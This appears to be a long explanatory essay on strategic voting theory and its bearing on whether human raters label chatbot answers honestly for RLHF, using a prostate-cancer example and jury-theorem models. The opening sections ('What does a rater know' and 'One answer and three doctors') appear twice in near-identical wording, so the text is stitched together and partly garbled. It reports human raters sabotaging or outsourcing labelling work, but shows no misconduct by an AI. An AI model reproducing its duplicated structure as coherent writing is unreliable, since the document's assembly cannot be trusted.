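# Strategic Voting with Private Information, and Whether Raters Label Honestly When Their Labels Train an AI System

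## What does a rater know, and what does a label do?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and then train the chatbots on those judgments, called labels. Many of the questions raters judge have a right answer that nobody at the company knows for certain, and each rater has only part of the evidence. Juries and committees face the same difficulty. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a majority vote can combine what individual voters know. Two centuries later, game theorists found that voters may do better by voting against their own evidence. Raters could have similar reasons to hide or distort what they know, as well as reasons that ordinary voters lack, because companies pay them by the task.

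### One answer and three doctors

A man has had his prostate removed because of cancer, and the pathologist found cancer cells of a less aggressive kind at the cut edge of the tissue. He asks a chatbot whether to have radiotherapy now or wait, and the chatbot recommends having it now. Three doctors must mark that answer correct or incorrect. A urologist has followed many such men and knows how often their cancer came back. A family doctor knows how the side effects of radiotherapy affect people over ten years. A radiation oncologist has read a trial that the other two have not, and would also like chatbots to recommend radiotherapy more often.

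Each doctor has a private signal, which is a piece of evidence about the truth that the others don't have. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal version. Everyone starts from the same prior belief, and each person then receives a signal that is more likely to be favourable when the favourable answer is true. Signals can be lopsided. In one of the paper's examples, about pandemic policy, a voter gets a "high risk" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, so most voters see an alarming signal either way. Similarly, a fluent chatbot answer may well look right to most raters whether or not it is.

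If the three doctors care only about marking the answer correctly, and care equally, they face a common-value question, which has a single right answer that matters in the same way to everyone, though nobody knows it for certain. The oncologist's wish means the question is no longer common-value. Suppose the facts support immediate radiotherapy for 40 of every 100 men in this position, and the oncologist wants the chatbot to recommend it for 55. A person's bias, written b, is the distance between the outcome they want and the outcome the facts support, so here b is 15 percentage points. This bias is a preference rather than a medical mistake, since the oncologist may know that the right figure is 40.

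Doctors' recommendations do differ by specialty. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, a 2013 survey, radiation oncologists were more likely than urologists to recommend radiotherapy after surgery for every pathological finding covered, by an average of 27 percentage points. The specialties disagreed about men with a low-grade tumour and cancer at the cut edge, like the patient above. But I would not use that gap to measure b.

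## What does a rater know, and what does a label do?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters (or annotators, or labellers), to judge the chatbots' answers, and then train the chatbots on those judgments, called labels. Many of the questions have a right answer that nobody at the company knows for certain, and each rater has only part of the evidence. Juries and committees face the same difficulty. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued in 1785 that a majority vote can combine scattered knowledge. Two centuries later, game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, found that voters may do better by voting against their own evidence. Raters could have similar reasons to hide or distort what they know. They could also have reasons that ordinary voters lack, because a company pays them.

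### One answer and three doctors

Suppose a surgeon has removed a man's prostate because of cancer, and the pathologist found cancer cells of a less aggressive kind at the cut edge of the tissue. The man asks a chatbot whether to have radiotherapy now or wait, and it recommends radiotherapy now. Three doctors must mark that answer correct or incorrect. A urologist has followed many such men and knows how often their cancer came back. A family doctor knows how the side effects affect people over ten years. A radiation oncologist has read a trial that the others have not, and would also like chatbots to recommend radiotherapy more often.

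Each doctor has a private signal, which is evidence about the truth that the others do not have. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal version, in which everyone starts from the same prior belief and each person then receives a signal that is more likely to be favourable when the favourable answer is true. Most people can still receive the same signal whichever answer is true. In one of the paper's examples, about pandemic policy, a voter gets a "high risk" signal with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. Similarly, a fluent chatbot answer may well look right to most raters whether or not it is.

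If the three doctors care only about marking the answer correctly, and care equally, they face a common-value question, which has a single right answer that matters in the same way to everyone, though nobody knows it for certain. The oncologist's wish means that the question is no longer common-value. Suppose the facts support immediate radiotherapy for 40 of every 100 men in this position, but the oncologist would like the chatbot to recommend it for 55. A person's bias, written b, is the distance between the outcome they want and the outcome the facts support, so here b is 15 percentage points. The oncologist may know that the right figure is 40 and still have this bias.

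Doctors' recommendations do differ along these lines. In *Radiotherapy after Radical Prostatectomy*, a 2013 survey, radiation oncologists were more likely than urologists to recommend radiotherapy after surgery for every pathological finding examined, by 27 percentage points on average. The specialties disagreed about men with a low-grade tumour and cancer at the cut edge, like the patient above. But that gap is a poor measure of b, because radiation oncologists may sincerely expect better results from radiotherapy. *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making* (2017) cites a study of 167 prostate cancer patients that attributed the link between specialty and treatment to patients' preferences and physicians' bias towards the treatments their own specialty offers.

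Suppose all three doctors believe beforehand that the chatbot gets 80% of such questions right, and that each private signal points the right way 70% of the time. The urologist's signal counts against the answer. Among 100 answers like this one, 80 are correct, and 24 of those would still produce an unfavourable signal; 20 are wrong, and 14 of those would produce one. The urologist should therefore think the answer is correct with probability 24/38, or 63%. After a favourable signal, the probability would have been 90%. A sincere vote is a vote for the option that looks best given only the voter's own signal and prior belief, so the urologist's sincere vote is "correct" after either signal. An informative vote changes with the voter's private signal and so reveals it. The urologist's sincere vote is therefore uninformative, and anyone counting the votes learns nothing about what the urologist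 saw in years of follow-up.

An honest label is the rater's own assessment of the item, but whether it reveals the rater's signal depends on the form. If the form has only two boxes, the urologist's honest label is the sincere vote, which is the same after either signal. If the form has a space for a probability, the honest label is 63% after an unfavourable signal and 90% after a favourable one, so anyone reading it can tell which signal the urologist had.

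An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. A strategy here is a rule for turning a signal into a vote. Adapting an example from Han and colleagues, suppose the oncologist favors radiotherapy and marks every recommendation of it correct, the urologist equally favors waiting and marks every one incorrect, and the family doctor follows the evidence. The majority decides. This is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing alone, but the two partisans' votes cancel out, so the family doctor's vote decides the outcome. If the answer is as likely to be right as wrong and signals are again 70% accurate, the group is right 70% of the time. If all three voted informatively, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and the two partisans would get their way exactly as often as before. But either partisan could then gain by returning to their fixed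 vote. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone can fail to be an equilibrium even among people who all want the right answer.

### Ignorance, idleness and misreporting

Suppose the chatbot's answer is wrong and all three doctors mark it correct. The family doctor was misled because the question left out the man's test results. The urologist did not read past the first line. The oncologist knew the answer was wrong but wanted more radiotherapy. The developer receives three identical labels, but a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the others. Fuller questions help the family doctor, and closer checking might get the urologist to read further, but the oncologist already had the information and made the effort.

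An honest rater can still lack the information needed to judge well, and in medicine this seems to be common. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty. They were no higher when the medicine itself was unsettled. Missing information therefore matters, although it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

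The 2.4% figure is evidence against physicians being harsh or lenient across the board, but it doesn't show that partisan raters are rare. An oncologist who slants only their labels for answers about radiotherapy would barely affect it, because that behaviour would fall within the 81.8% of variation that neither the grader nor the criterion explains.

There is direct testimony that some raters don't make the effort. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes contractors working on OpenAI's models. One had lost the job after letting an AI do the work ("I just needed a little boost"). Another said that among thousands of workers "there are tons that have been caught". A rater who does this may have a useful private signal, or could get one by reading carefully, but the label does not depend on it.

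Deliberate misreporting differs in that the rater forms an assessment and submits something else. Cox also quotes a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that it made much difference because so many others were rating too. A single anonymous account can't show how common sabotage is, but it does show that the motive exists.

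Theorists distinguish honest from strategic labeling more precisely than a manager could. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats a misreporting rater as someone who labels throughout as if they held different preferences. It leaves aside the rater who looks at a finished batch and flips a few labels, because flipping individual labels could also be a way of correcting noise, which would blur the comparison between truthful and strategic reports. For the oncologist, it is enough to ask what the label would be if it had no effect on the chatbot.

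### From a comparison to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way to train an AI system with labels. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides it into four steps. Raters rank outputs, someone combines the rankings if several raters judged the same output, engineers fit a reward model to the result, and the reward model's scores guide the chatbot's training.

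Developers currently use human raters. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and critique candidate replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Developers also use AI models to produce preference data, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

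In the simplest version, a rater sees one question and two answers and chooses the better answer. For the prostate patient, answer A might recommend radiotherapy now, and answer B regular blood tests, with radiotherapy only if the cancer returns. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong. Many forms let the rater say how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points. But developers often reduce this to "A" or "B" before training, which loses the detail that would have separated the urologist's 63% from 90%.

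A reward model is a model trained on such labels to score outputs. To get from comparisons to scores, engineers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale, which they often do not. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and on complex items can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can reproduce a circle.

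Engineers then choose the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons, in the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). For a single pair of answers that many people have judged, the fitted scores make the formula reproduce the observed split. If seven raters in ten prefer A, its fitted score is higher than the other answer's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

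A developer can combine labels at two points. One option is to take a majority vote on each pair before fitting anything, so that splits of 7–3 and 6–4 are both recorded only as a win for A. The other is to feed in every label separately and let the fitting combine them, which makes the gap 0.85 at 7–3 and 0.41 at 6–4. Rawat stresses that the second method is still an aggregation rule, even without an explicit vote, and that nobody chose this rule openly and it depends on whom the company sampled and which formula it fitted.

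The last step trains the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the version it started as. In the ideal case that Rawat sets out, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot can give only answers A and B, and starts by giving each half the time. If the raters split 7–3 and λ = 1, it recommends A, immediate radiotherapy, 70% of the time, matching the raters. With λ = 0.5 it does so 84% of the time, so a light penalty exaggerates whatever lean the labels had. If one of the seven raters who chose A switches to B, the 84% falls to 69%.

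The example is built to give one label a large effect. A real reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so a single label will usually change it far less, and labels on one question will also affect answers to others. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. According to Rawat, it has the same aggregation problem.

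### What the company is asking for

This leaves open what a rater's "own assessment" should assess. Coyne argues that raters can play three different roles, which developers seldom distinguish.

When raters serve as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a 2022 model, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. The honest label in this role is the rater's best guess at what the designers would say. If company guidance favours the cautious answer, a urologist who privately disagrees but marks that answer as better is doing the job faithfully. The designers lose nothing by overruling a rater they think is mistaken.

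When labels serve as evidence, raters know something the designers do not, and the designers would be irrational to ignore it. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot is right about the dosage of a medicine. The honest label is what the rater believes given everything they know, and the company should choose raters for their expertise. Raters can also give evidence about a community's standards, such as whether most people would find a phrase offensive. An honest rater may then have to report a view they do not share.

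In the role of authority, which is further from medicine, raters count because they are a random or representative sample of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature" for the system's behaviour. Coyne would use this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. An honest label reports how the rater, as a representative, thinks the system should behave, so favouring one outcome doesn't corrupt the label. The bias b also has no clear meaning, because no fact determines the outcome from which to measure it. A rater can still misreport, for example by exaggerating a mild preference to pull the result further.

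The oncologist could therefore give three different honest labels to the same answer, depending on whether the form asks what fits company policy, what is true, or what the chatbot should be allowed to recommend. Actual instructions are often vaguer. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne suspects that, given such wording, some raters follow policy, some their own knowledge and some community standards. He thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. It would also make honesty hard to audit, since an auditor who reads the instructions differently from the rater may mistake an honest label for a lie.

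The theory of voting on questions of fact fits labels best when they serve as evidence about a question that has a factual answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) requires that a decision be correct or incorrect by a standard that does not depend on the vote. Under Condorcet's theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% with eleven. Independence is the weak point, because doctors who trained on the same textbook or read the same misleading trial tend to err together, even when they vote by secret ballot.

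Pay also makes raters less like voters. Han and colleagues observe that economists' methods for buying truthful information assume people who don't care how it is used, whereas voters care about the outcome and aren't paid for their votes. A rater may fit neither description. For example, a radiation oncologist might be paid to rate chatbot answers and also hope that the answers will send more patients to radiotherapy.

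## Why might voters who all want the right answer vote against their own evidence?

An oncologist who wants more radiotherapy has an obvious motive to mislabel an answer. But even if the three doctors want only to mark the chatbot's answer correctly, under many voting rules they would do better not to vote as their own evidence suggests, for a reason that Condorcet's theorem leaves out.

### Condorcet's theorem

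Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right, and n is odd so that they cannot tie. Each person picks the right answer with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly k people are right. Condorcet's theorem holds that if p is above one half, P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. The voters can be barely better than a coin. At p = 0.51, a majority of 101 people is right 58% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 people 98% of the time.

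To see why, suppose two people join an odd-sized group. They can change the outcome only if a single vote separated the two sides. We can treat that case as a tie among all but one of the original voters, which the last voter breaks. The newcomers correct a wrong decision if the last voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a right decision if the last voter was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half.

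The theorem assumes that everyone has the same p and judges independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version for voters who share evidence. In that version, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the evidence is misleading on one question in ten, a thousand doctors will still get about one question in ten wrong.

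Condorcet also assumed that people vote for whatever their own evidence favours. Austen-Smith and Banks asked whether people who all want the right answer would do that.

### Three raters and a split vote

Three raters decide by majority whether a chatbot's answer is correct (state A) or wrong (state B). The two states are equally likely beforehand. Each rater reads the answer and receives a private signal, either "a" (the answer looks right) or "b" (it looks wrong). A correct answer looks right 90% of the time, but a wrong answer looks wrong only 60% of the time because fluent prose hides mistakes.

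A rater with signal "a" should believe that the answer is correct with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. A rater with signal "b" should believe that it is wrong with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. A sincere vote therefore follows the signal, which makes it informative as well. If the group rates 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and everyone votes sincerely, the majority accepts 486 of the 500 correct answers and rejects 324 of the 500 wrong ones. It is right 81.0% of the time, compared with 75% for one rater alone.

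Suppose one of these raters reads an answer that looks right. The rater's vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the result, only if the other two split, with one voting "correct" and the other "wrong". The raters vote at the same time, so none of them knows whether the others have split, but each can still work out what a split would mean.

The other two raters split more often over wrong answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%) than over correct ones (2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%). Among the 1,000 answers, that makes 240 splits over wrong answers and 90 over correct ones. Our rater receives signal "a", meaning the answer looks right, in 96 of the 240 and 81 of the 90. When this rater's vote counts and the answer looks right, the answer is therefore correct with probability 81/177, or 0.458, so the rater should vote "wrong".

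By voting "wrong" every time, the rater corrects 96 mistakes and causes 81 new ones, so the group now gets 825 of the 1,000 answers right. Sincere voting by all three is therefore not an equilibrium, even though they all want the same thing, because one rater can help the group by ignoring the signal.

The other two raters have the same reason to switch as long as they expect everyone else to be sincere. If all three switched, they would reject every answer and be right half the time. But once two of the raters know that the third always votes "wrong", they should go back to following their signals. Each of them is now pivotal only when the other has voted "correct". In that case, the answer has an 84% chance of being correct if it also looks right to the pivotal rater, and a 27% chance if it looks wrong.

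### A threshold that fits the evidence

Suppose someone could see all three signals before choosing the more likely state. The answer is correct with probability 92% if there are three "a" signals, 46% if there are two, 6% if there is one, and less than 1% if there are none. The evidence therefore supports accepting the answer only if it looks right to all three raters, but majority rule accepts it if it looks right to at least two. The 46% is the pivotal rater's 0.458, rounded, because a rater who holds "a" while the others split is in a group with two "a" signals and one "b".

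Requiring all three votes to accept an answer fixes the problem in this case. Sincere voters then accept 72.9% of correct answers and reject 93.6% of wrong ones, so the group is right 83.25% of the time. A rater is now pivotal only when the other two have both voted "correct". In that case, a rater with signal "a" should believe the answer is 92% likely to be correct, and a rater with signal "b" should believe it is 46% likely. Following the signal is best for both, so sincere voting is an equilibrium.

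Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, give the exact condition for a group of any size. Let q(A) be the chance of signal "a" in state A, and q(B) the chance of signal "b" in state B. If k of the n signals are "a", the evidence favours B over A by the ratio

L(k) = [(1 − q(B)) / q(A)]^k × [q(B) / (1 − q(A))]^(n − k).

Let γ be the prior odds of A multiplied by the ratio of the harm from wrongly rejecting A to the harm from wrongly accepting it. If each signal is strong enough to sway a person deciding alone, sincere voting under a rule that needs k votes for A is an equilibrium if and only if L(k) ≤ γ ≤ L(k − 1) for every voter. This means that k favourable signals must be enough to justify choosing A, and k − 1 must not be. In the example, γ is 1, L(2) is 1.19 and L(3) is 0.09, so a threshold of two fails and a threshold of three works. Austen-Smith and Banks proved that when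 voters share the same beliefs and weigh the two errors the same way, this is also the condition for the rule to make the best use of their signals.

A tie among the other voters gives a voter reason to vote against their own evidence only if there is some asymmetry, such as wrong answers looking right more often than right answers look wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty but supposes that the other eight have split 4–4. The juror notices that four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, and so votes to acquit. But four competent colleagues also believe the defendant is guilty. If signals are equally reliable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the prior is even, the other eight votes cancel out and the juror's own signal still favors guilt.

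An uneven prior is also an asymmetry, but it can have the opposite effect, as the urologist's case shows. With a prior of 80% and signals that were right 70% of the time, all three doctors would sincerely vote "correct" whatever they saw, and the group would be right 80% of the time. If the group instead rejects an answer only when all three doctors vote against it, a doctor's vote is pivotal only when both colleagues have voted "incorrect". If those colleagues follow their signals, a doctor who also has an unfavourable signal should think the answer only 24% likely to be correct, and should vote "incorrect". Voting by signal is an equilibrium under this rule, and the group is right 84.7% of the time. The urologist votes against a personal belief, and that vote reveals evidence that a sincere vote would have hidden.

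A tie is much stronger evidence in a large group. In the earlier example, answers look right 90% of the time when correct and 40% of the time when wrong. If 101 sincere raters decide by majority, the 100 other than any given rater split evenly on about 1% of wrong answers and essentially never on correct ones. A rater who assumes a tie should be almost certain that the answer is wrong, even if it looks right. Laslier and Weibull prove that if the two signals differ at all in reliability, sincere voting stops being an equilibrium under majority rule once the group is large enough. The threshold that fits the evidence in this example is 70 of 101 votes to accept an answer. It barely depends on how bad each kind of error is, and would rise only to 71 if accepting a wrong answer were ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

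However, the 101 raters lose little by voting sincerely. Their majority is already right about 99% of the time, and one rater who switched to always voting "wrong" would raise that by about 0.2 percentage points. Hardly anyone would do the calculation for so small a gain, and a mild dislike of voting against one's own opinion would outweigh it. Laslier and Weibull show that any such dislike, however slight, makes sincere voting the only equilibrium in a large enough committee. The pivotal argument is therefore most likely to change behaviour in small groups, where one vote often decides the result and people might notice that it does. A group of three or five raters per item is small enough, but experiments are needed to find out whether people actually reason this way.

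### The best a group can do

Even if sincere voting is not an equilibrium, some equilibrium always gives the group at least as good a chance of being right as sincere voting does. The economist Andrew McLennan proved this in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents* (1998) for groups whose members all want the same thing. Under any given voting rule, some set of strategies gives the group its highest chance of being right. If one member could gain by changing strategy alone, the whole group would gain too, since everyone has the same goal, and the original set would not have been the best. The best set must therefore be an equilibrium.

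So if sincere voters would nearly always get the right answer, there is some equilibrium in which strategic voters do at least as well. Condorcet's conclusion still holds in that equilibrium, even though voters may not vote sincerely, as he assumed they would.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, use nearly the same argument about rules. They picture a panel of doctors deciding on a risky operation. The doctors share the same values but read the case differently. Suppose the panel uses the best possible rule for turning informative votes into a decision. If one doctor could improve matters by voting some other way, the panel could have built that change into the rule and made it better, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was already the best. So informative voting is an equilibrium under the best rule.

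McLennan's proof does not say how a group would find its best equilibrium. The three raters have several to choose from:

| Rule and behaviour | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right overall | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all sincere | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% | No |
| Majority, one rater always votes "wrong" | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% | Yes |
| Majority, each rater with signal "a" votes "wrong" about 2% of the time | 96.0% | 66.1% | 81.05% | Yes |
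| Majority, everyone always votes "wrong" | 0% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Three votes needed to accept, all sincere | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.25% | Yes |

Under majority rule the best result is 82.5%, and to reach it the raters must agree on which of them will ignore the evidence. A committee that meets every week could do that, but raters who work from home and never learn who else saw the item could not. If all three must follow the same strategy, the best one is to vote "wrong" occasionally after signal "a", which improves on sincere voting by 0.05 percentage points. In the worst equilibrium everyone votes "wrong" whatever they see. The raters' evidence then has no effect on the outcome, and nobody gains by changing alone because no single vote can change the result.

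Good strategies can't fully make up for a badly chosen rule. The raters reach 83.25% only when the threshold changes, and then each can follow their own signal without coordinating. A developer who knows roughly how often bad answers look good would do better to adjust the threshold than to hope that raters will compensate for it, but error rates may differ between a question about radiotherapy and a question about tax.

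### When everyone must agree

A favourable signal was weak evidence because 40% of wrong answers produced one, so requiring all three votes worked well. Unanimity can do badly when the evidence is more balanced, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed for criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

In the model, n jurors vote once, without discussion, and convict only if all of them vote "guilty". Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Each juror gets a private signal that is right with probability p, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Jurors want a conviction if the probability of guilt is above q, so a high q means they demand strong proof.

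Suppose 11 of 12 jurors vote sincerely, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, and the twelfth has a signal of innocence. The twelfth juror's vote matters only if the other 11 all vote "guilty", which means there are 11 signals of guilt and one of innocence. The defendant is then guilty with probability above 99.9%, so the twelfth juror should also vote "guilty". But if every juror reasoned this way, all 12 would vote "guilty" whatever their signals. Their votes would then give no information about the defendant, and a juror with a signal of innocence would be right to act on it.

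The equilibrium lies between these extremes. Jurors with a signal of guilt vote "guilty", and those with a signal of innocence vote "guilty" with some probability s. Any one juror then votes "guilty" with probability G = p + (1 − p)s if the defendant is guilty, and I = (1 − p) + ps if the defendant is innocent. A juror with a signal of innocence must be exactly indifferent between the two votes, which requires

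(1 − p) · G^(n − 1) · (1 − q) = p · I^(n − 1) · q.

The left side is proportional to the expected harm of acquitting a guilty defendant when the juror's vote decides the verdict, and the right side to the expected harm of convicting an innocent one. For the 12 jurors, the solution is s = 0.82, so jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote "guilty" 82% of the time. The jury convicts 20.7% of innocent defendants and acquits 47.8% of guilty ones.

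A rule that needs only seven of the 12 votes does much better on both counts. Sincere voting is an equilibrium under that rule, and it convicts 3.9% of innocent defendants and acquits 11.8% of guilty ones. Adding jurors doesn't rescue unanimity, because each juror becomes more willing to vote "guilty" as the jury grows. As n increases, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant approaches

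[(1 − q)(1 − p) / (qp)]^(p / (2p − 1)),

which is 22.7% when p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. The probability of acquitting a guilty defendant approaches 1 minus the same bracket raised to the power (1 − p)/(2p − 1), or 47.0%. Under majority rule both errors would shrink towards zero.

The high rate of wrongful convictions depends on q. Jurors with q = 0.5 consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, but courts ask jurors to treat it as worse. At q = 0.9, a very large jury would convict only 0.5% of innocent defendants but acquit 90% of guilty ones, so unanimity would still waste most of the evidence. Peter Coughlan objected in 2000 that real jurors talk before they vote.

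A developer might use a similar rule for safety, releasing an answer only if all 12 reviewers approve it. A reviewer with doubts could reason that the doubts matter only if the other 11 have found nothing wrong, and so approve the answer. If reviewers think this way, the check is weaker than one would expect from 12 reviewers, and the company would see only their approvals, so it wouldn't know about the doubts.

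### Leaving the decision to people who know more

So far, all voters have had equally good evidence and have had to vote. If some know more than others, the less informed may help most by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) showed that this can be true even when voting costs nothing and the less informed have a clear opinion.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone prefers the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The rest believe with probability 0.9 that it is high. If all of these uninformed voters choose the status quo, one of their votes can change the result only if some informed voters have chosen the alternative, which they do only when the cost is low and the status quo is the wrong choice. If the uninformed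 all chose the alternative instead, one of their votes could change the result only when the cost is high, so it would again be wrong. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide, and an uninformed voter who voted could only cancel out an informed vote.

The swing voter's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. A company that wins an oil lease has usually overestimated the oil, because every other bidder thought the lease was worth less, and a sensible bidder allows for this in advance. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove a general version for voters, in which an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two candidates strictly prefers to abstain. Informed votes push the better candidate ahead, so that candidate is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one, and an extra uninformed vote is more likely to do harm than good.

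Raters with some evidence can face the same problem. Suppose an oncologist judges a type of answer correctly 95% of the time, and two general raters are each right 60% of the time. If all three vote and the majority decides, the group is right 81.6% of the time, much worse than the oncologist alone. If both general raters tick "not sure", the group is right 95% of the time. But if only one does, every disagreement between the other and the oncologist is a tie. If a coin settles ties, the group is then right only 77.5% of the time, so neither general rater should switch to "not sure" alone. All three voting is therefore an equilibrium, and so is only the oncologist voting. Raters who can't talk to each other may get stuck in the worse one.

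The better outcome is harder to reach if the form has no "not sure" box. The two general raters could then leave the decision to the oncologist only if one always marked "correct" and the other always marked "wrong". Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe this strategy for a committee with one perfect expert. In another of their examples, one of two voters is always right, the other is nearly always right, and a tie goes to the answer that was more likely beforehand. The weaker voter should always vote for the less likely answer, because the expert's vote then decides every case. An auditor looking at the weaker voter's record would see someone who ignores the evidence.

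Their remedy is to weight each vote according to the voter's expertise. With the right weights and threshold, informative voting is an equilibrium, because the rule already discounts the weaker evidence. In the example with the oncologist, suitable weights give 95% accuracy however the general raters vote. To set the weights, the company has to know which raters are experts on which questions.

If the system that combines the labels doesn't know how accurate each rater is, a "not sure" box lets raters use what they know about their own accuracy. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, studied large elections in which everyone has some evidence, but some people's evidence is better than others'. If people's accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, then in equilibrium only those with an accuracy of at least 71% vote, which is 59% of people. Voters are right 85% of the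 time on average, so the better option tends to be ahead, and a mistaken vote is about 2.4 times as likely to change the result as a correct one. Voting therefore helps only if a person is at least 2.4 times as likely to be right as wrong, which means an accuracy of at least 71%.

McMurray also found that this level of participation is the best possible when all votes count equally. Forcing everyone to vote would lose the information in each person's decision to take part. But the cut-off depends on how well informed the other voters are. If the best-informed person were right only 51% of the time, the cut-off would fall to 50.3%, and 56% of people would vote. A rater who is 65% accurate should therefore tick "not sure" among specialists and give an opinion among beginners. An instruction that reads only "choose this if you are unsure" omits this comparison with other raters, which raters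 can hardly make for themselves if they never see each other's work.

The case for "not sure" also depends on counting votes. *Voting as Communicating*, a later article on elections, considers voters whose ballots influence the winner's policy as well as who wins, and notes that the usual pivotal reasoning no longer applies once every vote shifts the outcome a little. A reward model fitted to every label separately is closer to such an election than to a jury.

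Even where votes are counted, a "not sure" box can help partisans, because they never have a reason to use it. In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36% of voters always support the first candidate and 28% always support the second. The other 36% want whichever candidate is better, but only one in ten of them knows which that is. If all the uninformed voters abstained, the first candidate would always win, because the second could get votes from at most 31.6% of the electorate, even with every informed vote. In equilibrium, about a quarter of the uninformed vote for the second candidate, whatever they believe, to cancel the first candidate's lead. The rest (about 24% of the electorate) abstain, and the few informed voters decide the election. To do the same, uninformed raters would need to know which way partisan raters lean, and by how much.

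## What changes when voters want different outcomes, and does discussion help?

In a typical group, everyone would change sides given strong enough evidence, but some need more of it than others, so the group doesn't divide neatly into partisans and people who only want the right answer. A family doctor might want radiotherapy only for men whose cancer is very likely to return, while an oncologist might also want it for men at moderate risk. A vote can still serve such a group well if its members know roughly how opinions are distributed and react to new evidence in the same direction. Discussion before the vote usually helps too, though people who know they disagree have reasons to mislead one another.

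### A shrinking band of voters

Suppose a country votes on whether every man in our patient's position should have radiotherapy straight after surgery. The right choice depends on the risk that the cancer returns without it, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely beforehand. Each voter wants immediate radiotherapy if the risk is above a personal cut-off, and these cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each voter also knows one man who had the surgery without immediate radiotherapy, and knows whether his cancer came back.

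If everyone knew the risk was 60%, then 60% of them would vote for radiotherapy. So a majority of informed voters would want it whenever the risk is above 50%.

A sincere voter who has heard of one relapse would put the risk at 67%, and one who has heard of a recovery would put it at 33%. A third of voters have cut-offs between those figures, so their votes would depend on what they had heard. The rest would each vote the same way whichever they had heard.

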